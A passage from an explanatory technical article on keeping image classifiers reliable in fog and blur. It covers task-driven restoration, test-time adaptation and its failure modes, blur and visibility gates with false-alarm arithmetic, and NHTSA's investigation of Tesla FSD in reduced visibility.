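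λ sets the weight of recognition relative to appearance. *Dirty Pixels* (2017) similarly trained denoising, deblurring and classification together. In its example pictures, which have both noise and blur, the jointly trained system corrected classification mistakes that standard restoration did not. Its pictures had more noise and artefacts than the standard ones and scored badly on PSNR. These few examples show that a picture can become easier to classify while looking worse, but not how often this happens.

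Recent work often builds on diffusion models, which generate pictures by starting from noise and removing it step by step. These models have learned from an enormous number of mostly clear photographs and can supply convincing detail that the degraded picture lacks. *UniRestore* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) builds on the image generator Stable Diffusion and first learns to repair the features of degraded pictures. An added module then learns to mix these repaired features with the generator's output, using separate settings for viewing, classification and segmentation. Its classification training used 80,000 ImageNet pictures with 15 kinds of synthetic degradation.

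Mixing in features from the actual picture matters because generated detail can be wrong. A generator may turn the grey shape of a bus in fog into a crisp lorry. *TaskTok* (2026) warns that sharper details from diffusion-based restoration can be irrelevant or misleading for recognition. *Restore What Matters* (2026) notes that a separate restorer often loses the features that distinguish one person from another. According to *Task-Sensitive Geometry of Representation Transfer for Object Detection under Image Degradation* (2026), researchers found in 2022 that better-looking pictures did not always improve detection.

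*TaskIR* (Tu, Yan and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence of how much training for recognition adds. It compared eleven restorers, all trained with some feedback from the recognition tasks, on ImageNet pictures with eight types of degradation. Four of the restorers show the range of results.

| Restorer | PSNR | Classification accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| MoCE-IR | 24.2 dB | 65.95% |
| NDR-Restore | 27.3 dB | 72.15% |
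| DFPIR | 28.2 dB | 72.13% |
| TaskIR | 28.3 dB | 73.00% |

The restorer with the lowest PSNR also gave the lowest accuracy, so fidelity matters when a restorer does badly. Among the better restorers, DFPIR's PSNR was almost a decibel higher than NDR-Restore's, but its accuracy was no higher. TaskIR's accuracy was 0.05 points above that of the next-best method, which is a tie because the standard error of each accuracy would be 0.2 points even with 50,000 test pictures. Removing any one of TaskIR's feedback components also changed accuracy by no more than 0.05 points. Tu and colleagues give no accuracy for unrestored pictures and no separate results for haze or blur, so the comparison doesn't show how much restoration helped.

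### Adapting the network

Test-time adaptation leaves the picture alone and changes a few numbers in the network. The simplest kind recomputes the means and standard deviations in batch normalisation, which no longer fit when fog weakens the responses of the filters. The program computes new ones from a batch of incoming pictures and uses them in place of the stored values, or blends the two. For the mean m of a filter's responses, the blend is

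m = (1 − α)·m_stored + α·m_batch

and the same for the variance. A larger α puts more trust in the new pictures. The procedure needs no labels and no training, and the engineer can undo it by restoring the old numbers. Saikia and colleagues' lower error on ImageNet-C came from this step alone.

A method called Tent goes further. Corti, Becker and Saukh (2026), in *No Frames, Just Frequencies*, describe how it combines new statistics with a small amount of training on the incoming pictures:

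1. Take a batch of unlabelled pictures and recompute the means and standard deviations in every normalisation layer.
2. Classify the batch and compute the average entropy H of the predictions, which is low when the network is confident.
3. Work out how H would change with each layer's learned scale g and offset b, leaving all other weights alone.
4. Change g and b slightly in the direction that lowers H, and go on to the next batch.

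The method relies on confident answers being right more often than hesitant ones. Its weakness is visible in the effect of one step on the scores. Lowering the entropy pushes the score of class k, which has probability p_k, by an amount proportional to

p_k·(ln p_k + H)

Suppose the network gives a picture probabilities of 0.6 for bus, 0.3 for lorry and 0.1 for boat. The entropy is 0.90, and the pushes on the scores are +0.23, −0.09 and −0.14, so the score for bus rises and the others fall, whatever the picture shows. This improves the network if most such pictures show buses, but if most show lorries, it raises the probability of the wrong answer.

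This loss doesn't prevent total collapse either, because a network that labels every picture "bus" with a probability of 1 has an entropy of zero, the lowest possible value.

Corti and colleagues saw signs of this in small networks meant for smart glasses. They tested three ImageNet classifiers on 63 mixtures of degradations, drawn from brightness changes, defocus or Gaussian blur, noise and digital faults. Minimising entropy clearly helped only the convolutional network, ConvNeXtV2-Femto. The method collapsed on the vision transformer and on a hybrid of the two designs. On the simpler task of deciding whether a picture contains a person, it lowered average accuracy by 2.6 points from 65.3 percent, while training on labelled pictures with the same degradations raised accuracy by 9.1 points.

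This was a slightly altered version of Tent that also changed each network's first block, which may have made it less stable. The mixtures are also harsher than a single degradation. Still, many modern networks have less to gain from this kind of adaptation. Vision transformers mostly use layer normalisation, which computes new statistics for each picture, so there are no stored averages to correct.

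Corti and colleagues' results don't show how much adaptation helps in fog, because their mixtures include blur but no fog. Saikia and colleagues' averages don't show this either.

### Batches that mislead

The accuracy of re-estimated statistics depends on the batch they come from. If the average response of a filter varies between pictures with a standard deviation of u, the mean of n unrelated pictures has an error of about u/√n, which is u/8 for 64 pictures and u/2 for four. With a single picture, m is that picture's own average, so subtracting it removes any information in the overall strength of the response. Corti and colleagues note that accuracy can drop sharply, or the network can collapse, when a device has only a few pictures to adapt to.

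A mixed batch causes a different problem. Suppose that half the pictures are clear and half are in fog that leaves 42 percent of the contrast. For an edge filter whose responses have a standard deviation of 1 in clear pictures, the foggy ones have 0.42 and the whole batch has

√((1² + 0.42²)/2) = 0.77

Dividing by 0.77 leaves clear responses 30 percent too strong and foggy ones still 45 percent too weak. This helps the foggy pictures a little but makes the clear ones worse. A camera on a vehicle driving in and out of fog banks would produce many such mixed batches.

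Unbalanced classes can do damage even without fog. For example, a filter might respond with 2 to pictures with wheels and with 0 to all others. If 10 percent of the training pictures have wheels, the filter's stored mean is 0.2 and its standard deviation is 0.6. On a busy road, 90 percent of the pictures may have wheels, so the mean response there would be 1.8, with the same standard deviation.

| Picture | Normalised response, stored statistics | Normalised response, statistics from the road |
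|---|---|---|
| With wheels | 3.0 | 0.3 |
| Without wheels | −0.3 | −3.0 |

The new statistics turn a strong sign of a vehicle into a weak one, because the calculation doesn't separate changes in the weather from changes in the subject. Entropy minimisation can then increase the error, because it raises the probability of whichever answers the distorted responses made most likely.

One proposed safeguard, SAR, skips pictures classed as unreliable and looks for network settings that can change slightly with little effect on the loss. Skipping low-confidence answers helps only while confidence still distinguishes right answers from wrong ones. In Fauzan and Surya's low-visibility tests, about half of the most confident answers were wrong, and a filter based on confidence would have let those mistakes through.

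### When a condition was too rare to train on

Adaptation is attractive for rare conditions because it uses the pictures that arrive during those conditions. A camera that takes one frame per second collects 64 foggy pictures in about a minute, more than the 36 foggy cutouts in the training set that Diet and colleagues made from BDD100K. But neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so they carry less information than 64 separate photographs, and they may show only one or two classes. Adaptation gives almost no benefit to someone who submits a single foggy photograph.

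Corti and colleagues use the incoming pictures more safely. The glasses send a short summary of each picture's frequencies to a paired phone or computer, where a small network identifies the type and strength of the degradation. The paired device then applies the same degradation to stored, labelled clear pictures and retrains part of the classifier on them. This is in effect matched training on demand, and because the stored pictures are labelled, it can't collapse into a single answer the way entropy minimisation can.

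On the 63 mixtures, the method raised ConvNeXtV2-Femto's accuracy from 38.0 to 59.3 percent. Knowing the exact degradation would have given 60.9 percent. The test was favourable, because the network that identifies degradations had trained on the same 63 mixtures, though with different pictures. That network can identify only ten degradations, which do not include fog or motion blur. Corti and colleagues expect it to treat any other degradation as the most similar of the ten, which could make the classifier less accurate than it was without the method.

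The haze equation could be used to add fog to the list if the stored pictures come with distances. The method's speed also suits fog better than blur, because fog often lasts for hours, while motion blur can change from one frame to the next. One round of adaptation took about 85 seconds on a laptop, even for a very small classifier.

Adapting the network cannot restore an object's contrast once it has fallen below the camera's noise or rounding. Entropy minimisation is especially risky in these conditions because it can train the network on confident guesses about grey pictures and leave the weights changed when the air clears. A system that uses it should keep a copy of the original weights and restore them when the fog lifts.

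## Can a deployed system notice that it cannot see?

Some of these remedies help only if the system can detect when to use them. Dehazing, for example, can lower accuracy in light haze. A classifier's confidence is a poor trigger because it stops falling in dense fog, and only some vision-language models decline appropriately when given the option. An engineer can instead put a separate quality check in front of the classifier. This check scores image quality without identifying objects, and the system uses the score to decide whether to classify the image, reject it or pass it to a person.

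### Measuring visibility and sharpness

A fixed camera can estimate visibility from one dark object at a known distance z, seen against the horizon sky. The engineer measures the object's contrast on a clear day, C_clear, and the system measures it again in use, C_now. By the haze equation, C_now/C_clear is the transmission t, so

V = 3.912·z / ln(C_clear/C_now)

If the contrast of a barn 50 m away drops from 0.80 to 0.20, visibility is about 141 m. The system has to undo the sRGB curve before measuring contrast. One object covers only part of the visibility range. At a visibility of 25 m, the barn keeps 0.04 percent of its contrast, which is too little to measure, so the system needs nearer objects as well.

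A moving camera has no such reference objects. The system must estimate t, for example from the dark channel, and estimate distance with a second network, whose errors carry over to the visibility estimate. A visibility sensor beside the camera makes both estimates unnecessary, but it measures only the air around it, and fog can be patchy.

The cut-off should come from tests of the classifier itself. Fauzan and Surya's models lost little accuracy down to a visibility of 62.5 m, so a gate set at the meteorological limit for fog, 1 km, would reject many images that these models can classify.

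Sharpness can be measured without knowing distances. One measure is the variance of the Laplacian, but plain surfaces score low even when they are sharp. For example, a wall whose shading varies by 40 brightness steps either side of its average and repeats every 50 pixels would have a variance of 0.2 in a sharp photograph. Fur with the same brightness variation but stripes five pixels wide would still have a variance of about 24 after a Gaussian blur with σ = 2. Any cut-off between those values would reject the sharp wall and accept the blurred fur.

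### A small network that detects blur

A network can learn to tell a plain wall from a blurred picture. Tran Thanh (2026), in *Edges Before Embeddings*, trained one on GoPro Large, a collection of frames from a high-speed camera. Each sharp frame has a counterpart with synthetic motion blur, so nobody has to label the pictures by eye. The network has about 3.3 million parameters and outputs one probability for "sharp" and one for "blurred". If the larger is below 0.60, the gate outputs "uncertain".

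The final version receives an edge map, which holds the size of the Laplacian at each pixel, along with the colour picture. It processes each picture at five sizes and averages the probabilities. The main score is

F1 = 2·P·R/(P + R)

P is precision, the share of alarms that are right, and R is recall, or sensitivity, the share of blurred pictures that the gate flags. The false-alarm rates in the table follow from the published precision, recall and accuracy.

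| Version | F1 | Precision | Recall | False alarms on sharp pictures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour picture only | 0.975 | 98.9% | 96.1% | 1.1% |
| With edge map | 0.980 | 99.8% | 96.3% | 0.2% |

The two versions ran on different hardware, but a network without the edge map scored 0.967 on the same hardware as the version with it, so the map seems to help. Tran Thanh reports that the gate takes roughly 7 milliseconds per picture on an ordinary processor, but that applies to a single picture size, at which F1 is 0.975. Achieving the best score takes about 35 milliseconds.

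These are good scores on a narrow test. Tran Thanh acknowledges that the study used one collection with one kind of motion blur, trained each version only once, and did not measure calibration error. The paper reports that temperature scaling did not improve F1, but it could hardly have done so, since it leaves the answers unchanged. The scores also exclude the "uncertain" pictures, which probably inflates them only slightly, because this group contains only pictures with a top probability between 0.50 and 0.60.

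This training does not teach the gate to recognise fog, and the edge map may even hide it. The program rescales each map by its own mean and standard deviation, which cancels out uniform fog just as recomputing the normalisation statistics does. The colour image still shows the fog, but the network has not been trained to treat it as a fault.

Picture size mattered more than anything else Tran Thanh varied. The best F1 was at most 0.89 with pictures 128 to 160 pixels across and reached 0.97 at 384 pixels. Scaling a picture down also shrinks its blur, so a gate that runs at 384 pixels can reject a picture that would be sharp once scaled to 224 pixels for the classifier.

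### False alarms when fog is rare

Suppose that a gate catches 99 percent of degraded pictures and raises a false alarm on 1 percent of clear ones. If 0.1 percent of the pictures in use are degraded, then 100,000 pictures include 100 degraded and 99,900 clear ones. The gate catches 99 of the degraded pictures and also rejects 999 clear ones, so only 99 of its 1,098 alarms, or 9 percent, are right. In general, with degraded share p, sensitivity s and false-alarm rate f,

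share of alarms that are right = p·s / (p·s + (1 − p)·f)

At p = 1 percent, half of the same gate's alarms are correct, and at p = 10 percent, 92 percent are. On a test set with equal numbers of sharp and blurred pictures, like the one for the blur gate, 99 percent are correct, which hides the high share of false alarms when p is low.

Raising the gate's threshold reduces false alarms but makes the gate miss more degraded pictures. The table is based on the assumption that the gate's scores for clear and degraded pictures follow two bell curves of equal width.

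| False-alarm rate | Degraded pictures missed, of 100 | Clear pictures refused, of 99,900 | Alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1 | 4,995 | 2% |
| 1% | 1 | 999 | 9% |
| 0.1% | 6 | 100 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 18 | 10 | 89% |

The best row depends on how much harm each mistake does. The 1 percent row beats the 0.1 percent row only if missing a degraded picture does more than about 180 times as much harm as refusing a clear one. When a phone app refuses a clear picture, the user loses a few seconds taking another, but a car that brakes hard for fog that isn't there may cause a crash.

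If 0.1 percent of pictures are degraded, about 8 percent of the alarms from Tran Thanh's colour-only version would be right, compared with 34 percent for the version with the edge map. The second figure is very uncertain because it depends on a false-alarm rate of 0.2 percent, which corresponds to only 2 mistakes on the 1,111 sharp frames in GoPro Large's test set. The true share of correct alarms could be anywhere from about 13 to 80 percent. Tran Thanh recommends choosing the threshold on a small sample of real traffic, but such a sample would contain hardly any degraded pictures when they are this rare.

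Degraded pictures also tend to come in clusters. If a weather service reports fog nearby, p might be 10 percent or more for the next few hours, and the system could lower its threshold during that time.

In video at 30 frames per second, a false-alarm rate of 1 percent means 18 false alarms a minute. If the errors were independent, waiting for ten alarms in a row would remove nearly all of them. It would also take a third of a second, in which a car at 108 km/h travels 10 m. But real errors aren't independent, because a pale wall or a low sun can make the gate raise false alarms for many frames in a row.

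### Tesla's reduced-visibility investigation

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver-assistance system that detects the road and other vehicles with cameras alone and requires the driver to supervise it. Tesla began to drop radar in mid-2021 and introduced a "degradation detection system", software meant to recognise poor visibility and warn the driver. This software acts as a gate for a whole driving system rather than for an image classifier.

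The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an inquiry on 17 October 2024. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) covers about 2.41 million vehicles. According to the CarComplaints.com article *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare*, four crashes prompted the inquiry, including one in which a Tesla Model Y struck and killed a pedestrian.

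On 18 March 2026, NHTSA turned the inquiry into an engineering analysis, which Electrek (2026) describes as the last step before the agency closes a case or pushes for a recall. The analysis covers about 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes in glare, fog or airborne dust, one of them fatal. The alleged defect is now a failure "to detect a degraded state and to warn the driver appropriately", whereas the 2024 allegation concerned the system's reaction to poor visibility in general.

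NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that, in the crashes the agency reviewed, Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) system failed to detect common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's files revealed more crashes of this kind, in which FSD lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. At 108 km/h a car travels 30 m in one second, so a warning one second before impact comes too late for the driver to stop.

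Tesla started work on an update on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash of November 2023 to NHTSA. By Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if it had been installed, though an earlier warning doesn't always prevent a crash. When NHTSA opened the engineering analysis, its concerns extended to the updated version, but it did not yet know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

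Tesla also said in April 2025 that it had developed "direct photon-counting", which would eliminate the degradation caused by glare. If this means the network works from the sensor's raw counts instead of a processed picture, it might also reduce the loss from rounding in fog, but it couldn't remove the random variation in the veil's light.

In July 2026 the agency sent Tesla 24 requests. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks how much time passes between the first appearance of fog or glare, its detection, the alert and the hand-over to the driver. It also asks for the greatest distance at which FSD can classify objects in fog. For two versions of the detector, it requests the number of training and test examples with fog, glare or dust, and the counts of correct and false alarms. With those counts and the share of driving done in such conditions, anyone could do the calculation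 above for Tesla's gate.

In the letter, NHTSA also asks what Tesla changed to reduce needless braking in poor visibility, and whether the system then missed more real hazards. It also asks why Tesla changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024. A less prominent alert makes false alarms less annoying, but drivers may also overlook it when the system really is degraded.

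One request concerns an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", whose contents are not public. Playtech.ro's *Tesla, pusă sub presiune de propriul document „Radar Saves Us”* points out that the title could be literal, ironic or about some narrow technical case, so the title doesn't establish that Tesla regards dropping radar as a mistake.

Tesla had until 12 August to answer. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline to 23 September for eight of the requests, including those on "Radar Saves Us" and needless braking, but not for the one on training data. The public may not see much of the answers. In an earlier phase of the case, Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation* found that nearly all of the 55 documents on the investigation's page were fully redacted or contained Tesla's requests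 for redaction.

In October 2026, Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* still described the case as an engineering analysis, and news coverage up to early December reported neither a recall nor a closure. Tesla began to release version 15 of FSD in November. UA.News' *Tesla begins rolling out Full Self-Driving v15* relays Tesla's claim of a 25-fold improvement in critical interventions, for which Tesla gave no absolute numbers. According to Sözcü's *Tesla yeni yazılımını tanıttı*, the new version should also adapt better to bad weather, but this describes the update and is not a test result.

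The case is weak evidence about image classifiers. A crash can result from the cameras, the detector, the tracking of other vehicles, the choice of speed, the warning or the driver, and NHTSA has not finished working out which failed. Its summaries don't separate fog from glare and dust. Nine crashes don't give a crash rate without the distance driven in such conditions, and NHTSA believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have hidden other crashes. NHTSA has asked Tesla how many foggy training pictures it had, but no public evidence links the crashes to a shortage of them.

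### What to do after an alarm

The simplest response to a degraded photograph is to ask for another one. This helps with blur but seldom with fog, which rarely clears within a minute. The system can also pass the picture to a person, or to a second classifier trained on degraded pictures. A false alarm then does little harm. Pei and colleagues' VGG-16 lost only 1.3 points on clear pictures after training on all haze levels, so a gate that only chooses between two networks can use a loose threshold.

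A car can slow down until it can stop within the distance at which it still detects obstacles. If that distance is d, the reaction time is r and the braking deceleration is a, the highest safe speed is

v = √(a²·r² + 2·a·d) − a·r

The table assumes that the system detects a stationary obstacle at half the visibility distance, where the obstacle keeps 14 percent of its contrast. It also assumes that the car brakes at 5 m/s², a moderate value for a wet road.

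| Visibility | Detection distance | Highest speed if software brakes after 0.5 s | Highest speed if the driver brakes after 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 100 m | 105 km/h | 72 km/h |
| 100 m | 50 m | 72 km/h | 43 km/h |
| 50 m | 25 m | 49 km/h | 24 km/h |
| 25 m | 12.5 m | 32 km/h | 13 km/h |

To choose a speed, the car needs an estimate of visibility in metres and a tested detection distance, so an alarm that only distinguishes "clear" from "degraded" isn't enough. Slowing down also carries a risk, because drivers behind may not see the slower car in time.

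Handing control to the driver requires an early, noticeable warning and a driver who is paying attention. NHTSA suspects that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD was impaired or that they had to step in. Tesla monitors drivers mainly with a cabin camera, but it warns in its manual that this doesn't work in poor light or when sunglasses or a hat hide the eyes, as Digital Trends reports. Version 15 is supposed to work with hats and sunglasses more often, but UA.News reports that it also relaxes the monitoring in the faster driving profiles. A driver who takes over in fog has to look through the same fog as the cameras and will usually have to slow down as well.

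Other sensors can supply information that is missing from the picture, but the manufacturer has to install them and combine their readings with the cameras'. Radar sends out radio waves and measures the distance and speed of whatever reflects them. Car radars use waves about 4 mm long, hundreds of times the size of a typical fog droplet, so fog hardly weakens them. But radar produces false reflections, and it can't show what a sign says or the colour of a traffic light. It can detect something 60 m ahead, which is enough for the car to brake, but often can't identify it.

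Lidar measures distance with laser pulses and works in the dark. Fog scatters its near-infrared light about as strongly as visible light, and each pulse crosses the fog twice, so if a fraction t of the light survives one crossing, t² survives the round trip. For an object at half the visibility distance, that is 2 percent. Unlike a camera, lidar can separate echoes from the fog and from an object by their arrival times, but in dense fog it also loses distant objects. In lighter fog, its distances could replace the estimated ones in the visibility formula.
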